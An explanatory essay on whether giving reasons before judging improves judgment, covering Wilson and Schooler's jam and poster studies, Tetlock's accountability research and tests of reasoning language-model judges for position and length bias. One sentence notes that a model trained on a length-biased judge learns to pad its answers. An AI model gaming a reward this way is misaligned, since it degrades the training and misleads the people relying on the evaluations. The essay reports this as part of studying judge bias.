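# Whether giving reasons improves judgment, in people and in language-model judges

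## What it means to give reasons before judging

Giving reasons before judging means stating why something is good or bad before rating or choosing it. Psychologists have studied its effects on people since the 1980s. More recently, language models have begun to grade other models' work, and researchers have started running similar tests on these judges.

A college student tastes several strawberry jams, writes down why each one is pleasant or unpleasant, and then rates them. A language model receives a question with two candidate answers, writes a few paragraphs comparing them, and then scores each one. Both give reasons before judging, usually because someone hopes this will improve the judgment. It did not improve the jam ratings. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply rated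 the jams. Giving reasons first has mostly helped language models so far. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that small models picked the better answer more often when they reasoned first.

A *model judge* is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use model judges mainly in benchmarks and training. Benchmarks combine the judge's verdicts on many questions to rank the models being tested. In training, the verdicts act as a reward. One model writes answers, the judge marks the better ones, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those.

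Both uses are sensitive to *bias*, a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not matter, such as an answer's length or its position on the page. Unlike random mistakes, which largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, a bias remains. Suppose two models are equally good, but one of them writes the longer answer on 80 questions out of 100. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will give that model an 80 per cent win rate, and adding questions will only make the wrong figure more precise. Bias is worse in training, because the model learns to pad its answers.

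### Four requests that sound like one

"Explain your judgment" can mean several things. The student with the jams had to list reasons for liking or disliking them, which psychologists call reasons analysis and which doesn't require anyone else to read the list. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, ran a similar experiment with posters and kept the reasons private. They told students in advance that nobody would collect the sheets. The experimenter then dropped the sheets in a waste bin, and the students put their ratings through a slot in a covered box. Worry about a reader is therefore unlikely to explain any effect the writing had on the ratings.

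Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone. It is nearly the reverse of giving reasons before judging, because a person who expects to defend a rating to a stranger may write nothing beforehand. The pressure comes from the audience and from what the person thinks the audience wants to hear.

Asking people to argue against their own view, which researchers call "considering the opposite", determines which side their reasons must support. A student who loves a jam, for example, has to find something wrong with it. Reasons analysis lets people give reasons for or against, so the same student could write only praise.

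Working out a problem step by step is different again, and it suits questions whose answer follows from the steps, such as whether a restaurant bill adds up. Anyone can redo the steps to find a mistake, but they can't check a reason like "I like it because it's chunky" in the same way.

For language models, the usual term is *chain of thought*, meaning text in which a model works through a question before giving its answer. The name suggests step-by-step calculation, but a judge's chain of thought can contain a list of merits, an objection to the first impression, a recalculation, or all of these. Jayarao and colleagues tested three small models from the Qwen 3 family, each with a "thinking" mode that can be turned on or off. They gave the judge the same prompt in both modes, so the comparison tests whether reasoning helps but doesn't control what kind of reasoning the model does. If thinking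 helps, the result alone doesn't show whether the model improved by checking steps or by looking for objections.

The effect of giving reasons also depends on the task. Marking two solutions to a maths problem is something like checking the arithmetic on a bill. Comparing two poems is closer to rating jams, a task in which people who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts, so the human research on reasons analysis is more worrying for a judge of poems.

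### Before the verdict or after it

A language model writes its output one token, or small piece of text, at a time, and computes each token from the text before it. If a judge writes "7" and then explains it, the model has computed the 7 from the prompt alone. The program collecting the scores reads that 7, so the explanation cannot change the recorded score. If the explanation comes first, the model uses it in computing the score, so it can change the score, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

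When a judge is told to "give a score, then explain it", the explanation cannot affect the score, but the instruction might, because it is in the prompt, which comes before the score. If someone then asks the judge to score the same answer again in the same conversation, the input includes the first score and its explanation, so both might affect the second score.

In people it is harder to tell whether reasons came before a judgment, since a person can rehearse them silently before writing down a number. But there is good evidence that people can explain a choice afterwards with reasons that played no part in it. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then explain the choice while sampling the chosen one again. On some trials the experimenters had secretly switched the samples, so the shoppers were tasting the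 one they had rejected. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Shoppers who missed a switch were explaining why they preferred the jam or tea they had rejected, and that explanation can't have led to their original choice.

### Better by what standard

To say that reasons improve or worsen a judgment, one needs a *criterion*, an outside standard for evaluating the judgment. The criterion could be agreement with experts, the number of correct answers, satisfaction with a choice some weeks later, or resistance to irrelevant features. A change that improves judgment by one criterion can worsen it by another.

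The jam study judged people's preferences against those of experts. Wilson and colleagues themselves later raised the objection that people who disagree with the experts but are happy with their jam have made no mistake. The poster experiment therefore measured satisfaction instead, by telephoning the students an average of 25 days after they had taken a poster home.

*Self-Knowledge*, a review by Wilson and Dunn (2004), cites harm from analysing reasons on several criteria. People who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts, were less satisfied with their choices and were worse at predicting their own behaviour. The feelings they stated were also less closely linked to what they later did, and sports fans predicted the results of basketball games less accurately. The basketball finding is the hardest to dispute, because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It is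 also the only one of these findings that did not come from Wilson's own research group. Still, finding harm by such different standards is better evidence than the jam study alone would be.

For model judges, the criterion is usually a label. RewardBench, the benchmark Jayarao and colleagues used, consists of pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the labeled answer.

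*Consistency* is how often a judge keeps its verdict when an irrelevant feature changes. It can be measured without knowing which answer is right. The simplest test is to swap the order of the two answers. Jayarao and colleagues also added sentences to the prompt that should not affect the verdict, such as a statement that 90 per cent of people preferred a particular answer, that an answer came from ChatGPT or a human expert, or that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter.

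A consistent judge can still be a bad one. A judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same answer when the positions are swapped, so it is perfectly consistent under that test, but its accuracy is only the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better. A judge that always picks the second answer reverses itself on every swap, so its consistency is zero, yet it gets exactly half the pairs right if every pair appears in both orders. Swapping positions therefore reveals position bias but not length bias. Detecting length bias requires changing the length, which Jayarao and colleagues did by having another model pad the worse answer in pairs whose answers could be verified.

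Real judges can also become more accurate without becoming more consistent, though the contrast is less dramatic. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, where the differences between answers are subtle, thinking raised the accuracy of the largest of the three Qwen models from 60.1 to 78.8 per cent. On the same category, its consistency when the prompt named an answer's supposed author fell from 85.7 to 83.7 per cent. The fall could easily be noise, since the bias tests used 1,000 examples across the whole benchmark and only some came from Chat Hard, but consistency did not show even a small gain alongside the large gain in accuracy.

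### What people know about their own judgments

Much of the suspicion that giving reasons can harm judgment goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker might. Their explanation will be right when the real cause is noticeable and seems a plausible cause, and wrong otherwise.

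Their best-known demonstration was partly an accident. In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. The experimenters had been trying, without success, to influence choices in such displays through smell. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually all of them denied it. The swap test checks model judges for this same position bias.

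People also cited influences that had no detectable effect. Students watched a film while a power saw made a noise in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, yet 55 per cent of them reported that it had lowered at least one. Noise seems a more plausible reason to dislike a film than a place in a row does to admire stockings.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the near-total failure in their studies is weak evidence of how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They added that their own guesses about what would sway people were no better than the participants'.

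Critics thought the 1977 paper's conclusions were far too extreme, and Wilson, one of its two authors, later partly agreed. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he gave up the distinction between mental contents, which people can observe, and mental processes, which they cannot. The original argument had rested on that distinction, but if a song brings back a memory and the memory brings back another, it is unclear whether the chain is a series of contents or a process. Wilson argued instead for the narrower claim that people have to infer the causes of a response when unconscious processing produces it, but have privileged access to them when conscious thought does. He concluded that the 1977 argument was wrong about responses produced by conscious thought.

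The concession is real but hard to apply. A customer who orders a chicken sandwich after thinking about health seems to know why, but an earlier encounter may have prompted that thought without the customer realising it. Wilson also kept much of the original scepticism. In one study in the book, students recorded their moods for five weeks, and things like their sleep and the state of their friendships, then estimated which of these went with their moods. Other students, who knew nothing about them, guessed for a typical undergraduate and were just as accurate. Both groups thought sleep was related to mood, but for almost everyone it wasn't.

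The current view of introspection is more favorable, at least for simple mental operations. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, cites evidence that people can report where their attention went during a visual search, or whether they were rehearsing something in memory. It is still unclear whether this ability extends to knowing why one likes a person or a product. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, objects that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, failing to name a cause is not a failure of introspection. That may be right, but a shopper who doesn't know that a product's position is influencing her choice still can't correct for it by listing reasons.

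Even in its strongest form, the 1977 claim implies that people's reasons will often be wrong, but not that stating them makes the judgment worse. For that to happen, people have to believe the reasons they give. According to Wilson and Dunn, they do, because they don't notice that their reasons are incomplete. They take their attitude to be whatever the reasons imply, and for a while at least it becomes their attitude. A student who could write the list and then disregard it would presumably rate the jam just as before.

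## Jams, courses and posters: choices made after analysing reasons

Wilson and Dunn claim that people adopt whatever attitude their reasons imply. The claim rests on experiments in which students analysed their reasons and then rated or chose something. The jam tasting is the most famous of these experiments, but it is also one of the smaller ones, and critics have examined its procedure closely.

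### The jam tasting

Wilson and Schooler took their expert opinions from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. Seven trained tasters had scored 45 strawberry jams on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, and the magazine had ranked the jams by their average scores. Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Because these ranks are far apart, students who disagreed with the experts were disagreeing about more than small differences in quality.

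Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* sets out the procedure step by step for teaching purposes. The 49 students ate nothing for three hours beforehand and then, one student at a time, tasted a teaspoon of each of the five jams. About half were told to analyse why they felt as they did about each jam. After tasting all five, these students listed their reasons on a sheet, which the experimenter then threw away. The others listed their reasons for choosing their university major after the tasting. Both groups therefore wrote down reasons and had a gap between tasting and rating, but only the first group's reasons were about jam. A second experimenter, who didn't know which group a student belonged to, then handed out the 1-to-9 rating scales.

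Wilson and Schooler compared each student's order of preference with the experts' order using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged .55 for the controls and .11 for the students who had analysed their reasons, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, a piece in The MIT Press Reader by Ben Newell and David Shanks, two psychologists who have criticised the study.

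With five jams, the correlation between a student's ranking and the experts' can be calculated by squaring the difference between the two ranks for each jam, adding up the squares, dividing the total by 20 and subtracting the result from 1. If a student agrees with the experts except that she swaps the best jam with the third-best, two jams are each two places out, the squares add up to 8 and the correlation is .6, slightly above the controls' average. If she swaps the best jam with the fourth-best instead, the squares add up to 18 and the correlation is .1, about the average after reasons analysis. By the experts' standards, the second swap is a gross mistake, because it puts a jam from the bottom third of the magazine's list above the other four.

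An average of .11 was too low to distinguish statistically from no agreement. The students may still have had definite preferences, based on qualities that mattered less to the experts, rather than rating the jams at random. Wilson and Schooler think this is roughly what happened.

### How reasons could change a preference

Their explanation is *reweighting*, a change in how much each attribute counts towards an overall evaluation. Suppose a student's liking for a jam depends on its flavour and its chunkiness. When she isn't asked to analyse her reasons, she gives flavour a weight of .8 and chunkiness .2. Jam A scores 8 for flavour and 3 for chunkiness, while jam B scores 5 and 8. She rates A at .8 × 8 + .2 × 3 = 7.0 and B at .8 × 5 + .2 × 8 = 5.6, so she prefers A.

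Now someone asks her to write down her reasons. Flavour is hard to describe, but chunkiness is easy, so she writes mostly about chunkiness and concludes that it must matter a lot to her. Her weights become .3 for flavour and .7 for chunkiness.

| | Flavour | Chunkiness | Rating with weights .8 and .2 | Rating with weights .3 and .7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam A | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Jam B | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 7.1 |

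She now prefers B, although neither jam tastes any different to her.

A smaller shift would not have changed her choice, because A scores higher as long as the weight on flavour is above .625. If A had been better on both attributes, no change in the weights could have made B score higher. So reweighting can reverse a preference only when each option is better on at least one attribute, and it will tend to favour the option whose merits are easier to put into words.

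Giving reasons can harm judgment even when the reasons are true, and a false reason doesn't always harm it. Wilson and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like a painting because of its nice colours. Even if the colours had nothing to do with it, the reason is favourable, so the person goes on liking the painting. They also doubt that anyone would be misled about a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and those are probably the real ones.

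The example assumes that .8 and .2 were good weights to begin with. Wilson and colleagues think that people left to themselves often make a choice that satisfies them, even if they couldn't say how. Disrupting a bad first reaction could be an improvement, and they give fear of public speaking and racial prejudice as examples. They also cite experiments in which people focused on how they felt about something without trying to explain it. This did not disrupt their attitudes in the same way, which suggests that the harm comes from explaining rather than from self-examination in general.

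Some independent evidence suggests that people misjudge their own weights in roughly the way the example requires. In their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks describe research that infers people's weights from a long series of their judgments and compares these with the weights they say they use. People tend to overstate the weight of minor considerations and understate the weight of major ones. Among 13 professional stockbrokers, the correlation between inferred and stated weights was only .34. A stockbroker who began to act on his stated weights would shift weight from what had mattered most to what had mattered less.

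Newell and Shanks think that such results exaggerate people's ignorance. In one of the studies they describe, doctors made prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at charts of 12 doctors' inferred weights and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, so the doctors evidently knew something about how they decided. But recognising one's weights on a chart is easier than putting them into words, which reasons analysis requires.

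A different experiment in the review is a better guide to whether reporting one's weights does harm. Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to predict an outcome from several clues and, on every trial, rate how much they had relied on each clue. The ratings agreed well with the inferred weights, and having to give them made no difference to overall accuracy. But these people rated a fixed list of clues, so clues that were easy to describe could not crowd out the others, whereas the students in the jam study had to come up with their own reasons.

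### Choosing courses

In Wilson and Schooler's second, larger experiment, 243 students received detailed information about nine psychology courses they could take the following term, so their choices had consequences for them. The "experts" were students who had already taken and evaluated the courses. One group of participants only read the information, and another wrote down why they would or wouldn't want to take the courses. A third group rated each piece of information as they read it, according to whether it made them more or less likely to take the course.

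According to a summary of the experiment, Wilson and Schooler found that the students who had written reasons and those who had rated everything were both less likely than the controls to register for the highly rated courses, but no more likely to register for the poorly rated ones. Writing reasons had a weaker effect than rating everything. The stated preferences of students who had written reasons did not differ significantly from those of the controls. The effect of writing reasons was thus smaller than the jam result alone would suggest.

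According to Wilson and Schooler, analysing reasons led to poorer choices by directing attention to the wrong criteria, as in the example of the chunky jam, whereas rating every attribute did so by making the options look alike. Suppose a student cares about only two things in a course, the teaching and the subject, and the description also contains four facts that hardly matter to her. Course A scores 9 on both the teaching and the subject, course B scores 3 on both, and the two courses score 5 on each of the other facts. If she considers only the two things she cares about, A leads by 6 points. If she rates all six facts and counts them equally, A averages 6.3 and B averages 4.3, so A's lead shrinks to 2 points. Some small thing like a convenient timetable might then be enough to make her choose B. This is close to the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken a prediction.

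Analysing reasons does not seem to work in the same way, since it would then have made students' ratings of the jams more similar. Wilson and colleagues report that the gap between a student's highest and lowest rating was not reliably smaller after reasons analysis, either for jams or, later, for posters. In the worked example with jams A and B, the gap grows from 1.4 points to 2.6, and the student ends up with a clear preference for the other jam.

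This difference affects how the harm can be prevented. Leaving out the irrelevant facts should help a student who would otherwise rate them all, but it would not help one who has just written half a page about a jam's chunkiness.

The two causes may be harder to separate in practice. Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, repeated the course experiment with a modified procedure. Students who reflected on how they were deciding processed less of the information and were generally worse than the controls at telling important facts from unimportant ones. They also indicated that they had not weighted the information as they should have, so they probably had not deliberately adopted a strategy suited to the task. This supports the claim that introspection can make course choices worse. But the failure to distinguish important facts seems closer to what Wilson and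 Schooler found after students rated everything than to a shift to a few bad criteria.

### Taking a poster home

Both experiments used other people's opinions as the standard for good judgment. But a student can disagree with the experts and still be happy, so Wilson and colleagues used the poster experiment to measure students' own satisfaction some weeks later.

The researchers expected students who analysed their reasons to be less happy with their choices, because they thought the new weights would not last. In the jam example, the student takes home a jar of B because she has been thinking about chunkiness. At home she no longer has to give reasons, so after a while flavour counts for .8 again. She then rates her jam 5.6, when she could have had one she rates 7.0.

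Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two were paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh. The other three were meant to be funny: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two photographs of cats with captions. About half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, with half a page for each. The controls wrote about their major, their choice of university and their career plans.

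After the students rated the posters, the experimenter told them that the study was over and that they could have a poster as a gift. She left each student alone with bins of posters, rolled up so that only their blank backs showed and she could not tell afterwards which one the student had taken. The researchers found out later by counting the posters left in the bins.

| Poster | Liking (1–9), controls | Liking (1–9), after reasons | Share choosing it, controls | Share choosing it, after reasons |
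|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Of the 21 controls, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with only 14 of the 22 students who had analysed their reasons. On average, the second group still liked the paintings a little better than the funny posters, but the averages had moved much closer together. Individual students used about as wide a range of ratings as before, so the averages probably moved because more students had come to prefer the funny posters, not because they had become indifferent.

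Their written reasons fit this explanation. For each funny poster, students gave about two reasons for liking it and one for disliking it. For the paintings, the favourable and unfavourable reasons were nearly balanced. Almost every student in the control group preferred a painting, so these reasons probably don't fairly represent what attracted such students to the posters. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a picture of water lilies. Research assistants also judged how much liking each student's reasons expressed, and their judgments correlated .93 with the ratings she gave afterwards.

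The telephone interviewer reached 40 of the students and asked each whether she still had the poster, whether she had hung it up and whether she planned to keep it over the summer. The interviewer also asked how much she liked it now and how much money she would want for it. Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale with an average of zero. The controls averaged .26 and the students who had analysed their reasons averaged −.26, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

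The students who analysed their reasons became disappointed with their posters only after choosing them. Before choosing, they had rated the poster they went on to take slightly higher than the controls rated theirs, so analysing reasons had not simply put them off posters. Their disappointment also went against the well-known tendency for people to like something more once they have chosen it, which psychologists explain as a way of reducing the discomfort of having given up attractive alternatives.

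If students were unhappy because temporary weights had led them to the wrong poster, those who analysed their reasons but still took a painting should have been as happy as the controls. They were less satisfied than the controls, though more satisfied than those who analysed their reasons and took a funny poster. This fits the explanation less well, but one of these two groups had 14 students and the other had 6, so the pattern could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues also warn against reading much into the comparison because the students sorted themselves into the groups by choosing. The overall difference in satisfaction doesn't have this problem, because students were randomly assigned to analyse their reasons or not. It is still uncertain whether the return of the old weights caused that difference.

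The later opinion may not always deserve more weight than the one given in the laboratory. Wilson and colleagues concede that attitudes formed by analysing reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. For a poster, the later opinion seems the right one to use, since the owner chooses it in a few minutes and then lives with it. It would be a worse criterion for a job offer, where the feelings of the person who decided are not what matters most.

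### People who know the subject

If reweighting explains these results, analysing reasons should affect people less when they know a lot about what they are judging. According to Wilson and colleagues, knowledgeable people's beliefs are more consistent with one another, so whichever beliefs come to mind will support much the same opinion.

A short list of reasons can misrepresent someone's opinion when her beliefs are mixed. Suppose she has nine favourable beliefs about a painter and one unfavourable one, and writes down three of the ten at random. At least two of the three must be favourable, so the list always matches her overall opinion. If she instead has six favourable beliefs and four unfavourable ones, her opinion is still favourable on balance, but one time in three her list will contain more unfavourable reasons than favourable ones. If she then adopts the opinion the list implies,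 she will have changed her mind without learning anything new. The reasons that occur to people are not a random sample, and she will change her mind more often than this if the unfavourable ones are easier to describe.

The earliest evidence Wilson and colleagues cite for this is a 1989 study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, which found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while people who knew a lot did not. The less knowledgeable people also gave more mixed reasons, which were more likely to conflict with their initial attitudes.

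In the poster study, the researchers measured a student's knowledge by the number of art courses she had taken. Among students with few courses, those who analysed their reasons gave the paintings a lower average rating than the controls did (5.56 against 7.39) and the funny posters a higher one (6.08 against 3.63). Among students with more courses, the two groups' ratings were closer, at 6.50 against 6.25 for the paintings and 4.97 against 4.17 for the funny posters. As predicted, students with more courses also gave more consistent reasons about the paintings, but not about the funny posters, which art courses don't help students judge.

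The results went in the predicted direction, but the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers had no data on art courses for the first eight students, which left 35 across four groups. The test of whether knowledge changed the effect on ratings gave a p-value of .10, meaning a difference this large would occur about one time in ten by chance alone. The same test for later satisfaction gave .14. A test of the specific prediction, that students with little knowledge who analysed their reasons would be less satisfied than everyone else, was significant. Knowledge made no detectable difference to which poster the students took.

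A study of doctors provides some support from outside Wilson's group. Mamede and colleagues, as described in Newell and Shanks's review, had doctors diagnose complex cases either immediately or after working through them in a structured way. Experienced doctors were 50 per cent more accurate when they deliberated, while novices did worse. Diagnosis differs from choosing a poster because it has a correct answer, and these doctors had a procedure to follow instead of a blank sheet. But the result goes further than the claim that knowledge protects people from the harm of deliberating, since the experienced doctors benefited from it.

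### Newell and Shanks's objections

Newell and Shanks accept the numbers in the jam study, but they object to its reputation as proof that too much thinking is bad. They also object to the further inference that the unconscious mind knows better and people should rely on it. They note that Wilson and Schooler concluded more cautiously that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making."

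Newell and Shanks point out in The MIT Press Reader that the students' ratings closely matched their reasons. A student who said she liked a jam for its fruitiness then rated it highly. So the students did know the immediate basis of their ratings, even if it differed from the experts' basis. Newell and Shanks suspect that some students were also trying to look consistent, in case someone compared their reasons with their ratings.

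The procedure makes the second suspicion unlikely, because it kept both the reasons and the ratings private, as in the poster study. Students may still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves. But reweighting would also produce a close match between reasons and ratings, since the reasons could hardly have changed the ratings if the students had ignored them. The match is evidence against the idea that writing reasons left the students confused about what they liked.

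The order of tasting and writing is a more serious problem. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to explain their reaction to the first jam after tasting four others. With the taste fading, they may have relied on whatever was easiest to remember and describe. According to a footnote in the original paper, five participants in an early version of the experiment wrote their reasons for each jam immediately after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Newell and Shanks call this suggestive but say five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

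Fading memory can't be the whole explanation, because the controls also tasted all five jams, filled in a questionnaire and then rated the jams from memory, and they averaged .55. If memory played a part, the harm would have to come from trying to describe a taste that had faded. This is plausible, because describing a face from memory can make people worse at recognising it afterwards, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. If that happened with the jams, the harm might disappear when people can examine what they are describing as they write.

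The timing may have exaggerated the jam result, but it is unlikely to account for the general effect. In the poster study, students wrote their reasons while sitting about three metres from the posters, so they did not have to remember what the posters looked like, and their preferences still changed. The course experiment also used written information instead of a taste that could fade from memory.

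Newell and Shanks also ask where the controls' good judgments came from. The controls largely agreed with trained tasters, so perhaps they were doing something similar, which might well have included conscious thought. In their 2014 review, Newell and Shanks suggest that people who write down reasons bring in extra considerations and give them too much weight. On this view, the poorer judgments come from thinking badly rather than from overriding a wise unconscious, so they are not evidence against conscious thought.

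Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, replied that they offer no evidence that people take in extra considerations when they analyse their reasons. Uhlmann also argued that the suggestion does not explain why a student who notices something new about a poster, and genuinely changes her opinion because of it, should be less happy with the poster afterwards, or why her stated attitude should be a worse guide to her behaviour. Uhlmann thought it more likely that people lack full access to what shapes their attitudes.

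The reply is partly convincing, but a new consideration can be genuine and still fade. A student might notice a joke in a cartoon poster, choose the poster because of it, and be tired of the joke three weeks later, without any unconscious influence. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons probably faded from memory once the poster was on the wall. The later dissatisfaction shows that the new preference was temporary, but it doesn't show whether the old one had conscious causes.

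Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether to ask someone for reasons. Newell and Shanks agree that deliberation sometimes produces bad decisions, citing Wilson and Schooler as an example. Both sides also describe the damage in nearly the same way, as giving considerations the wrong weight. They disagree about whether the person was ever aware of the better weights, which would matter for a remedy. If people can learn to notice what drives their first reaction, they could be taught to write better reasons, but if they can't, it may be safer not to ask for reasons.

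### Replications and sample sizes

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam experiment (the same procedure with new students), though one may exist. The teaching guide by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel contains a full procedure and graphs of results, but those results are from the original study. Tordesillas and Chaiken's experiment is the closest to a replication of the course study, but they changed the procedure. The poster experiment, by Wilson's own group, tests the same idea with a different object and a different criterion. A related claim, that people choose better after being distracted than after thinking, did badly when other laboratories tested it, which is a reason to repeat the jam experiment too.

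The samples were small even for their time. The jam study had roughly 25 students in each group, so its estimate of the effect's size is very imprecise, and the true difference between the groups could be much smaller than .55 against .11. The course experiment was five times as large and found a weaker effect of analysing reasons, but it differed in so many other ways that the larger sample may not explain the weaker effect.

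In the poster study, the difference in what the students took home depends on very few people. Eight of those who had analysed their reasons took a funny poster, compared with one control. If one of the eight had taken a painting instead, Wilson and colleagues' test would not have reached the usual threshold for significance. The change in ratings is better evidence that analysing reasons changed the students' preferences, because it was statistically stronger (p < .01).

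## Justifying a view to an audience

The students in the jam and poster studies wrote their reasons for no one else to read, and the researchers took care to keep them private. People who explain a judgment at work usually do so for a manager, a client or a court. This accountability can affect what they think before they write anything. Whether it helps or harms their judgment depends largely on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

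*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes experiments whose results seemed to conflict. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look tough. In other experiments, people who expected to explain themselves paid more attention to evidence against their first impression. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed the *social contingency model* in 1985 to explain when each response occurs.

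### The social contingency model

In the model, people want to avoid the disapproval of whoever they answer to, preferably without thinking too hard. A council official, for example, might have to recommend for or against a new bus lane and then defend the recommendation to a councillor. If she knows the councillor hates bus lanes, and she hasn't said anything yet, the easiest thing is to recommend against the lane. Tetlock called this shortcut the acceptability heuristic.

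If she doesn't know what the councillor thinks, she can't take the shortcut of adopting the same view. She has to anticipate objections from either side and prepare answers. This is *pre-emptive self-criticism*, looking for objections to one's own view before committing to it. But if she has already published her recommendation, changing her mind would make her look weak, so she looks for more arguments to support it. Tetlock called this *defensive bolstering*.

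Only pre-emptive self-criticism is likely to help her find out whether the bus lane is a good idea. Agreeing with the councillor leads to a good recommendation if the councillor happens to be right, and bolstering helps her better defend the recommendation she would have made anyway.

People can combine these responses. The official might guess at the councillor's view, lean towards it and prepare for objections. She might also try to avoid the question. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) looked at people under conflicting pressures, who could work out a complicated compromise, but could also pass the decision on, put it off or leave the situation.

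### Four issues and four audiences

Tetlock and colleagues tested the model on 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. The researchers told one group that everything they wrote would be anonymous and that people at another institution would analyse it. The rest expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some heard nothing about this person's views, some heard that the person was consistently liberal, and some heard that the person was consistently conservative.

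The researchers also varied the order of writing and judging. Some participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings about each issue before they rated the policies on seven-point scales, such as unfair to fair. The others rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. Everyone who was going to have a conversation knew about it before doing either task, so the order determined whether they had already taken a position when they started writing. The two orders and four kinds of audience made eight groups of about 40 people each.

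Two trained scorers then marked each participant's written thoughts from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, which depends on how many distinct considerations the writer recognises and how the writer connects them. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric and that civilised societies don't kill to avenge crimes got a 1. Someone who felt torn, because some crimes seem to demand the death penalty but courts make mistakes, got a 3 for seeing two considerations without relating them. Another participant got a 5 after explaining that the question looks different to victims and to criminals, and supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt is certain. Nobody got a 7, which requires an awareness of complex trade-offs between values.

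A scorer's hopes can affect this kind of scoring, so one of the two scorers did not know the hypotheses or which group had written what. The two sets of marks correlated at .87, and where they differed, the researchers used the blind scorer's marks.

### What the audience changed

| Audience | Liberalism (1–7), wrote first | Liberalism (1–7), rated first | Complexity (1–7), wrote first | Complexity (1–7), rated first |
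|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who wrote first moved towards their audience's views when they knew them. Those expecting a liberal partner were 0.69 points more liberal than those with no audience, and those expecting a conservative partner were 0.43 points less liberal. The second shift may have been smaller because of the political climate among the participants, who listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

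Having to justify their views to an unknown audience hardly changed people's average opinion, but it made their thoughts more complex, raising the average complexity mark from 1.56 to 2.05. The higher average is still only about halfway between the marks for the one-sided and torn answers on capital punishment. But marks varied little between participants, so the half-point increase is roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation, a large effect for a psychology experiment. The increase was statistically significant on three of the four issues, and the results for the fourth, tuition fees, went in the same direction.

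The participants who faced an unknown audience were probably doing more than hedging. Moving their answers to the middle of every scale, where nobody could disagree very sharply, would have pulled the average towards 4, but it only fell from 4.80 to 4.68.

Among participants who rated first, the same unknown audience had the opposite effect and lowered complexity from 1.64 to 1.39. They had already told the researchers their position, expected to defend it, and wrote down reasons why they were right. The model had also predicted some of this simplification in people with no audience, because people like to seem consistent to themselves, but their thoughts were about as complex after a rating as before one.

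The bolstering in this experiment can't have made the recorded opinions worse, since participants had already handed them in. The risk is to their next judgment, because someone who has just spent twenty minutes building one side of a case is in a poor position to reconsider it.

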